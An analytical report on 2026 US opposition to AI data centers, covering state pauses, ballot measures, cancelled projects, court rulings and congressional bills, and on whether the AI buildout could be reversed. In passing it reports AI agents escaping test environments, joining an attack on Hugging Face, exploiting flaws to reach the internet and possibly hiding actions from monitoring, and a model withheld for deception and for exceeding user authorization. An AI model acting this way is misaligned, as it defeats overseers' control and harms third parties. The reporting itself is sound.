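In October, environmental and neighborhood groups complained that the agency had approved some permits despite the pause, and the agency shut down its online filing system. Critics also said that Abbott had set no clear timeline and had left out most mid-sized projects. Gina Hinojosa, his Democratic opponent, called the audit a ploy to protect his chances of reelection.

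Hinojosa beat him on November 3. Ten days later the governor's office notified the environmental agency, which resumed approvals on November 16. One of the first was an air pollution permit for a $24 billion gas-powered data center that SpaceX plans to build at Starbase, its site near Brownsville. The county's commissioners had voted against the tax break SpaceX wanted, but they could not block a state permit.

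Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised to halt all data center approvals until the Legislature passes protections for Texans. John Hall, who runs an environmental research center in Houston, thinks a governor can largely do this alone. But she may find it harder than Abbott did, because he had appointed the regulators who carried out his pause, and they serve six-year terms. Hinojosa might fill a seat at the environmental agency in January or have to wait until September. Her other promises, ending tax breaks and giving communities a say over sites, need approval from the state Senate, which Republicans still control.

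Her promise also gave developers two months' notice. Companies have been hurrying to get approvals before she takes office, so announcing the pause early may have let some projects avoid it.

### The November votes

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia.

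| What voters did | Type of measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Ban on all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved | Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Ohio |
| Approved | Public vote required for some large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
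| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved | Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected | Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected | Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Ohio |
| Rejected | Data centers on city-owned land | 1 | Nevada |
| Rejected | Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
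| Rejected | Review of certain large developments | 1 | North Dakota |

The exception is the last row, the town of Harwood, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Rosebud Consulting counted 44 restrictive measures, so the total depends slightly on what one includes.

The 40-to-1 result somewhat exaggerates how one-sided national opinion is. Nine of the measures were advisory. Ohio held 21 of the 41, and four of those concerned parcels in the town of Wilmington. Measures on data centers usually reach local ballots where residents are already fighting one. Still, polls of the whole electorate also show opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed new data centers in their own community, and 56 percent called the issue a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*).

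The number of candidates the issue elected is harder to determine. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) that it was difficult to trace any candidate's defeat to data centers, because voters connected them with the cost of living in general. The CBS exit poll supports his caution, since most Republicans it surveyed also did not want a data center nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans.

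Voters nevertheless elected candidates who had promised pauses, including Hinojosa and Deb Haaland, the Democratic governor-elect of New Mexico. Haaland has pledged to stop new large projects by executive order on her first day. When four New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December lawmakers were drafting one that might last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). In Ohio both leading candidates for governor had promised restrictions.

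New Mexico's change came in large part from Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus near the Mexican border that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. Nathan Small, who chairs the state House's budget committee, was an early backer of the campus and now supports a moratorium. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four original sponsors, suspects that converts like him will weaken the rules that follow. Her worry is reasonable, because a politician can support a pause on new campuses without giving up the one he helped bring in.

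### The projects that stopped

Community opposition stopped 16 American data centers in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to figures from the firm Relae reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally rejected seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae put the planned investment at $64 billion.

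Developers intended to spend an average of $4 billion per project, but where actual spending has been reported, it was far smaller. The largest plan to collapse in 2026 was the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which called for up to 37 buildings on 2,100 acres at a cost of roughly $100 billion. A court voided the rezoning of the land. Compass, one of the developers, pulled out in April after spending "tens of millions" of dollars and years seeking approvals.

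Amazon had spent more on its site in Ashburn, in Loudoun County. Early in 2026 it paid George Washington University $427 million for a 122-acre campus, and in July it filed plans for four data center buildings. County officials disputed what the zoning allowed. In October Amazon agreed never to build data centers there, to donate 25 acres, and to give $5 million to the county's housing fund. Most of the remaining land will be used for housing and other mixed-use development. These details come from the ZeroHedge article, which drew on the Washington Post and other outlets.

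Amazon lost only part of the $427 million, because it still owns most of the land. The 25 donated acres have a stated market value of about $65 million, or $2.6 million an acre. If the remaining 97 acres are worth the same per acre, Amazon holds about $250 million of land and has lost about $180 million, including the gift to the housing fund. The actual loss could be quite different, because the land needs rezoning and a county supervisor said Amazon had paid about four times its assessed value. The purchase price equaled about half a day of Amazon's capital expenditure at its third-quarter pace.

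New York had arranged for LILCO to recover its money from customers in exchange for giving up Shoreham, whereas in Loudoun, Amazon paid the county. Amazon says it has invested $63 billion in the county, so it had far more to lose from a long legal fight there than from giving up a single site.

Vantage Data Centers gave up its Trident project in Aurora, Colorado, on November 23. The 1.5-million-square-foot building, on 108 acres, would have used 500 megawatts and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates (OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*). Neither the city nor Vantage seems to have said how much the company had spent. Trident had only reached the site plan stage, so Vantage had presumably paid for design, applications and perhaps land, but not for the chips that make up most of a data center's cost.

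The news reached Aurora's city council just as residents had gathered to speak against the project, according to CBS News' *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium*. The council then voted unanimously to stop reviewing new applications across much of the city until the end of September 2027. It had rejected similar proposals in August and October. Days later, residents learned that Microsoft had applied hours before the vote to build a data center nearby.

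Amazon and Vantage dropped their projects after September, so Relae's third-quarter figures do not include them. Any such count also misses projects that companies never propose because they expect to be refused. Archie Hall of The Economist considers this deterrence a bigger risk to the industry than the moratoriums.

### What the pauses leave alone

Nearly all the measures apply to future approvals. Data centers already running may continue, and those under construction generally may too. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, counts 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity in nine states with promised or ordered pauses. It considers 56.7 gigawatts already under construction less exposed to the pauses.

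Other estimates of the likely effect are much smaller. Before the election, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed each project in areas with moratoriums and expected delays to only 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts, in three projects. The audit could not include pauses by Hinojosa and Haaland, who did not yet have the power to order them. Morgan Stanley counted 50.8 gigawatts, including 10.6 under construction, in states where the elections might bring restrictions.

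Cleanview's planned total also probably overstates what the pauses could stop, because developers abandon many plans for other reasons. Goldman Sachs assumes that only 50 to 60 percent of scheduled capacity ever starts up. In October it still expected American data center capacity to grow from 64 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 90 gigawatts at the end of 2027, only 5 gigawatts below its earlier forecast for that date.

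Projects under construction are safer partly because of vested rights, the kind of protection that the German utilities had for their electricity allowances. The protection grows as the developer commits more to the project. In some states, a company can demand compensation once it has spent money on physical construction, but not if it only owns land and holds a permit, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), which is written largely from a developer's point of view. Rights vest at different points in different states, and courts have decided few cases about data centers.

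Data center developers spend heavily on land, engineering and utility contracts before construction begins. Suppose a company has spent $300 million on these when a county adopts a moratorium. In a state that protects a project only after physical construction has begun, the company may have to wait out the moratorium. If it had already started building, it could argue that the county must exempt it or pay. This rule gives developers a reason to break ground early, much as the nuclear executive recommended in 1981.

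Developers can also argue that the town had no authority to adopt a moratorium, that its definition of a data center is too vague, or that it lasts too long. Courts often accept a pause of up to about a year while officials write rules. Legal 500 considers a permanent ban on a lawful land use almost certain to fail, which would put the five full bans that voters approved in November at risk. That view may be overconfident, since state laws differ and voters adopted these bans directly. Developers have already sued Hill County in Texas and the cities of Urbana, Ohio, and Eagan, Minnesota.

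Experts expect Hinojosa's pause to spare projects already under way. Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told reporters that a governor cannot freeze a project halfway through construction. Michael Webber, an energy specialist at the University of Texas, said everything now under development or construction would continue, because stopping it would be hard and expensive. He also thinks taking back tax breaks negotiated under Abbott might be illegal.

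### Work halted by judges

Vested rights are much less use when the original approval was unlawful, and the clearest threats to sites in progress have come from courts.

The case closest to a halt during construction was in Botetourt County, Virginia. On November 23 Judge Michael Doucette ruled that the county had broken the state's open-meetings law when it adopted an agreement for a data center. He cancelled the resolution and ordered all work connected with the agreement to stop, according to WVTF's *Judge rules in data center FOIA lawsuit, orders construction halted* (2026). The developer was working for Google (Dickens, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*). News reports did not include how far construction had progressed or how much had been spent. The county can correct its mistake by holding a proper public hearing, so Google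 will probably be able to continue. The ruling gives opponents another chance to persuade the county's board, now that approving a data center has become unpopular.

In May a Minnesota judge halted a $1 billion Google data center, due to start construction in July, because of doubts about its environmental review. The developer estimated that the delay could cost it $5 million or more (ENR's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*). In September a California judge overturned Imperial County's approval of a data center of nearly a million square feet, so county planners must start again (KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026)). New Mexico's Supreme Court paused two permits for Project Jupiter after environmental groups argued that the state had denied them due process (Utah Public Radio's *New Mexico pressed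 pause* (2026)). Oracle said it remained committed to the project.

None of these orders ended a project, and none followed spending on the scale of Shoreham's. A developer that loses on procedural grounds can redo the procedure. The delay does the most harm when the company has already ordered chips, which lose value while they sit unused.

### The response in Washington

President Trump's administration has sided with the developers. Trump said that communities rejecting data centers would become "backwards and poor". In October he urged developers to pay local people a "dividend" to win their support. After the civil rights group NAACP sued Elon Musk's company xAI, the administration asked a federal judge to let it join the case on xAI's side because it considered the company's data center in South Memphis critical to military work (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center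 Fight against NAACP*).

Developers can use federal land to get around local refusals. A company with permission to build a solar farm on federal land beside Boulder City, Nevada, asked to build a data center there instead. In June the Bureau of Land Management agreed without a new environmental review because it considered the two projects essentially alike. The Interior Department's own appeals board found them "fundamentally dissimilar" and suspended the approval in September, and the bureau withdrew it to reconsider (KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*). In a November vote that does not bind the federal government, nearly 71 percent of Boulder City's voters rejected data centers on a large area of city land, according to KVNF's opinion piece *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026).

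Companies have proposed at least 17 data center campuses on federal land in six western states, and 115 conservation and advocacy groups have asked for a pause there (Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*). Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill on November 11 that would require Congress to approve such projects.

On September 16 the House voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in a vote of 57 to 43 (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026)). Critics called it symbolic because regulators could consider the rule and then decline to adopt it.

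A national moratorium still had few supporters in Congress at the start of July (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On November 17, two weeks after the election, leading and incoming House Democrats called for one (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes regulations on artificial intelligence (WHYN, *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers*, 2026). This condition is much broader than those in the state pauses because it concerns the technology as well as the buildings.

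Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold 56 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes there. Trump could also veto a moratorium, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The bill could become law before 2029 only with many Republican votes.

A bill that makes data centers cover their own costs has better prospects, partly because the industry is asking for something similar. On November 5 OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centers need, and called on lawmakers to write rules. The technology policy group Chamber of Progress wants Congress to require the same of all campuses using 100 megawatts or more. Such rules would address complaints about electricity bills, but not those about noise, water or AI itself.

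On December 1 the city council of Denton, Texas, voted 6 to 0 for a 90-day moratorium. The same day, at a conference in Washington, Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio described a single "mega data center bill" for the Congress that begins on January 3. The bill would regulate new data centers without pausing them. It would make developers pay for their power and disclose their water use, and it would ban secrecy agreements with public officials, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

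## Whether the AI buildout could be reversed

A reversal of the AI buildout could mean four things. Officials could refuse a single site, the industry could grow more slowly than companies plan, governments could close data centers that already operate, or they could stop the development of more capable AI. Each outcome has a fairly close parallel among the earlier programs.

| Outcome | Closest historical case | Where it stands in December 2026 |
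|---|---|---|
| One site refused | Wyhl, a German reactor that politicians gave up after protests | Common: 16 American projects in the third quarter |
| Growth slowed | American reactors, 100 of which utilities cancelled by 1982 while finished ones kept running | Possible, through state pauses and tighter lending |
| Existing data centers closed | Germany's phase-out | Not an aim of the main bills in Congress |
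| AI development stopped | The American supersonic transport, which Congress ended while Europe finished Concorde | Short pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic |

Stopping AI development would not require closing data centers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a plan in which governments ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. Companies could keep running their existing models, so much of the money already spent would still earn a return.

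A freeze on data center construction would have little effect on AI development. Companies could still train models in their existing data centers, using methods that keep improving. By the estimates Barnett cites, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. People who object to noise and water use can support the same moratorium as people who fear advanced AI, but it would do much less to address the second group's concerns.

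### The five conditions, applied to AI

The economics of the AI buildout have only partly worsened. The four largest spenders' combined free cash flow fell by 70 percent in a year, but their cloud revenue grew by 39 to 103 percent. The supersonic transport and Shoreham, by contrast, had rising costs and a shrinking market at the same time. The most likely cause of a sudden fall in AI demand is a large AI developer running short of money. OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing its stock market listing until next year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If investors turned OpenAI down, the cloud companies would lose one of their biggest customers and part of their reason to build.

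Only the federal government could stop the whole buildout, though hundreds of outside bodies can stop a single data center. In 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Fortune (2026) reported. These were temporary limits on finished products, and no official tried to stop the companies from building.

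The AI buildout faces a coalition of people worried about cost and people worried about the environment, and that coalition is broader than the one that beat the supersonic transport. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) called restrictions on giant data centers the rare issue with huge support from both parties in Congress. An ABC News poll found that 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centers in the country and 72 percent opposed them in their own community, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) in American Journal News, a partisan outlet. The small gap suggests that most opponents object to more than having a data center nearby.

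Companies could split this coalition by paying for their own electricity. Saxena reported that Representative Landsman wants to let federal regulators fine companies up to $15 million a day if they fail to cover their costs. But a company that builds its own gas plant to avoid raising other customers' bills also adds noise and air pollution. Supporters of the supersonic transport had a similar problem, because quieter engines made the plane less profitable.

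The AI buildout has had a shock and now faces a party that needs the issue, but the shock and the party's issue are different. The shock was a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The election was mostly about data centers and electricity bills. It gave Democrats a House majority of at least 259 to 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

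An accident that harmed many people would probably link the two issues, as the Fukushima disaster gave Angela Merkel a reason to act just before a difficult state election. Without such an accident, Democrats can satisfy most of their voters with rules on power and water.

Nobody has worked out how to compensate those who would lose from a reversal, and the sums are much larger than in the earlier cases. Long Island's customers took on $4.2 billion to end Shoreham, while the four largest AI spenders have put about $1.2 trillion into long-lived assets since the start of 2024. Companies could argue that the federal government had urged them to build. The German court protected investments that owners had made after parliament encouraged them, but American courts would apply different law.

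Germany's agreement of 2000 suggests that it would be cheaper to let owners use up what they have bought. Under the depreciation schedule worked out earlier for Alphabet, about a quarter of a year's spending remains on the books after six years. A law that barred new servers but let existing data centers run would therefore cost owners less the longer it let them run. Landsman has already raised what happens after a data center closes, because he wants developers who lease farmland for 20 years to give it back.

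### The case against reversal

Supporters of the supersonic transport and the Super Collider had to win funding from Congress every year, and both programs ended when Congress refused it. AI companies pay for the buildout themselves, so opponents in Congress would have to pass a law to stop it, over a Senate filibuster and President Trump's veto. Deadlock in Congress, which endangered the earlier programs, would let the buildout continue.

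The buildout also has customers, which the supersonic transport, the collider and Zwentendorf did not. Swedes kept their reactors in 1980 largely because a quarter of their electricity already came from them. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, expects this to become harder as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI. He also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own persuasive systems, though he thinks governments could reverse the companies' influence.

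The most influential argument in Washington against halting the buildout is rivalry with China. In an opinion article, *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, Lacalle (2026) describes a national moratorium as an open-ended ban, because it would last until Congress agreed on everything from labor policy to the meaning of safe AI. He notes that China can finish a 100-megawatt data center in less than 12 months, compared with about 24 in the United States. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips. In his view, a moratorium would add a self-imposed shortage of data centers in the United States.

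Lacalle reasonably argues that in a race, the rate of adding computing matters more than the amount a country already has. The United States leads on both measures in his figures. It holds 72 percent of the AI computing installed worldwide since 2022, and its share of new computing rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China expects its data center capacity to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 60 by 2030. Goldman Sachs expects American capacity to grow by 26 gigawatts in 2027 alone, although the two counts may not define capacity in the same way. A one-year pause would narrow the American lead without ending it, but a pause of several years would be far more dangerous.

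Rivalry did not save the supersonic transport, even though Nixon said the only question was which country would build it. But a foreign airliner was not a military threat, whereas American officials regard AI as a weapon as well as a product. Both parties take the rivalry seriously. In November, members of both pushed for tighter controls on chip exports to China, according to Lau and colleagues.

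There are also many builders and many possible sites. Suppose a project needs four separate approvals and has an 80 percent chance of getting each one, which gives it a 41 percent chance of getting all four. If the developer applies in three places and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one site succeeds is 79 percent. Local refusals can therefore be frequent without greatly reducing the total built nationally. According to Lacalle, local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion worth of projects in the first half of 2026. Some of these projects were only delayed, and others will presumably reappear elsewhere.

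### The case for reversal

The calculation above assumes that refusals are independent, but they are becoming less so. When a governor pauses permits, every site in the state fails at once. Democrats gained six governorships in November and will hold 30, their first majority since 2011. They also won full control of six more state governments. Not all of these Democrats want moratoriums, but developers can no longer assume that a refusal in one state makes a neighboring state more eager.

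Federal land may also become a less reliable alternative. At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have recently proposed or endorsed bills to keep data centers off public lands, American Journal News reported. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will lead the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, is working on her own bill. Trump can veto such a bill, but as chairwoman, she can still hold hearings and demand documents, as Proxmire did in 1970.

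Having many builders makes the AI buildout harder to reverse, but less so if they all face the same trouble. Dozens of utilities ordered the 100 American reactors that never opened, and they cancelled for similar reasons, chiefly lower forecasts of electricity demand and difficulty raising money. AI companies share customers, chip suppliers and increasingly lenders, so a fall in demand would hit them together. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter. If lenders and shareholders stopped covering the difference, the companies would have to slow down, even without a vote in Congress.

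Slower growth is the most plausible kind of reversal. Companies would order less, which requires neither compensation nor 60 votes in the Senate. It could also be quick, because companies have to replace their servers about every six years. A company that stopped buying them would lose computing capacity much sooner than a utility that stopped building reactors would lose generating capacity.

Closing existing data centers is much less likely in the next few years. Their owners have vested rights, their customers depend on them, and towns have built budgets around their taxes. The moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced would come closest to doing so, since Lacalle says it would freeze expansions as well as new construction. If regulators treated replacing old servers with more powerful ones as an expansion, the freeze would slowly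 make existing data centers obsolete.

Members of Congress have started to call for a halt to AI development itself. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said after the election that a pause should be a first-day priority for the new House. Her party has the votes to pass such a bill in the House if it stays united, but Senate Republicans can block it.

### Pauses that the developers chose

In 2026, AI developers halted some of their own work after spending heavily on it. A developer that discards a model gets nothing back for the computing time spent training it, though the chips can do other work.

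OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described a two-week pause, for models the company intended to release, in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It took both steps because of the Hugging Face attack and because it suspected that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it checked. *Path to Astra*, a September post, reported that OpenAI had restarted the large run on August 28.

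Anthropic made a similar decision. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, halting training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training on October 1.

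On October 22, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)), so OpenAI had restarted training on its own judgment.

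The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the better test of sunk spending, because the model was nearly ready for customers and a company ruled by its past spending would have released it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing an account in The New York Times, reports that OpenAI scrapped the release in late September because the model did not meet its safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized or at telling them what it had done.

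Less than two months later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work. OpenAI presumably carried over much of what it had learned from GPT-6.1, so the loss was smaller than the cost of the discarded model. The episode is closer to Boeing dropping the swing wing from its supersonic airliner than to Congress ending the airliner program. None of the pauses lasted long enough for either developer to lose its place in the industry, and no report has linked them to a cancelled data center.

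Competition limits how long such pauses can last. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among developers that AI may soon need to slow down, and an equally common belief that no company can risk doing so alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters during the August pause that the industry had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

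### Keeping the option to stop

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let governments control the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within days, more than 1,200 people had signed. They wanted governments to be able to impose a pause later, which would amount to creating a new veto point, but they did not ask for a pause itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

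Any power to reverse the AI buildout would have to be in place before anybody needed it. People can inspect an abandoned reactor, but a finished AI model is software. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. He mostly recommends preparations, such as tracking where AI chips are, keeping their production in a few countries, and developing ways to tell training from ordinary use.

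The House version of the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, though written for another purpose, might help a little with the tracking. It would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would not cover chips, and it sets no amount for fines.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the economic argument for caution mathematically. People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Using it is risky because they cannot undo it, while waiting delays benefits they want soon. Restraint today therefore has an option value, because it preserves the ability to stop later if the technology proves too dangerous.

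Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −40 if it is dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of danger. Going ahead now is worth 5 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 8 but reveals whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is worth 7.2 on average, because people can cancel a dangerous technology before it does harm. If they learn nothing by waiting and go ahead anyway, the average falls to 3.2.

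That last possibility is the usual objection to pauses. The same paper argues that the 2023 public letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The paper dates from June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, which weakens its claim about harm. But developers also learned about the danger by building the models.

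### Earlier research on restraint

There is evidence beyond the seven cancelled programs that societies can give up a valuable technology. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists dozens of technologies that governments or inventors delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries began or considered. The list also includes a ten-year AI program to build "machines that think," which the American defense research agency DARPA ended in the early 1990s, moving the money to more practical computing.

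Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget the ones they didn't build. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Studies of cancelled megaprojects have the opposite bias, because people remember the expensive failures.

Some of his examples are weak. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but batteries were also much worse than gasoline engines for a long time. Restraint explains little if the technology was not competitive. Maas's essay *No True Scotland* defends including odd and premodern cases, but accepts that recent societies like ours may teach us more. For AI, a few well-documented recent cases are more useful than a long list.

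*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws on Jeffrey Heninger's work on nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators also hold technologies back because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful.

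Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Builders usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and American companies stopped learning this way when they stopped building reactors. A long halt in data center construction could have the same effect on builders, but it would probably affect AI researchers less, because they can work with the computers they already have.

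In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant begun after that year would open in the United States until 2023. That person might have expected a war or an economic collapse, but Heninger says regulation made new plants uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing. He thinks regulation could do the same to AI. His account overstates the role of regulation, because American utilities cited lower demand forecasts more often than changing rules as the reason for cancelling reactors.

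AI Impacts gives several reasons its cases may not apply to AI. It is least sure that anyone in these cases could have captured the value they gave up. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air for everyone, while AI companies expect to keep a large share of what AI earns. Inspectors can recognize a reactor early in construction, but they may not be able to tell a data center that trains AI from one that updates a search engine. A country that builds half as many reactors roughly halves its risk, whereas a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

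Maas had similar reservations. He thought countries had found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when its path to profit was long and uncertain, a single institution controlled it, and the public disliked it. In 2022 he considered all three conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike has since grown enormously, at least toward data centers. The other two conditions now look even less likely to hold, because AI already earns large revenues and several rival companies are building it.

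Research on why organizations abandon individual AI systems does not settle whether the buildout could be reversed, partly because ending one product is far easier than ending an industry. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines such decisions using a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. Its incident cases come from a search for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal", so they include no comparable systems that continued.

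People disagree more sharply about what a lasting halt would require. The AI researcher Nora Belrose and the writer Matthew Barnett, who did not write *The Closing Window*, fear that only a worldwide police state could enforce a permanent ban. Heninger replies that progress usually depends on a few centers of innovation, which seldom move to another country when regulation crushes them. Advanced chips also come from a handful of companies. His evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, and he acknowledges that there is much less evidence for pauses of a thousand years. His argument is persuasive for the next few decades, as long as training a dangerous model still takes thousands of chips.

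An international halt would also have to be acceptable to China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from the years after 1945, when the great powers briefly discussed giving up atomic weapons. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. One lesson in the review is that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's advantage. A freeze on AI computing at today's levels would lock in an American advantage, since most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.
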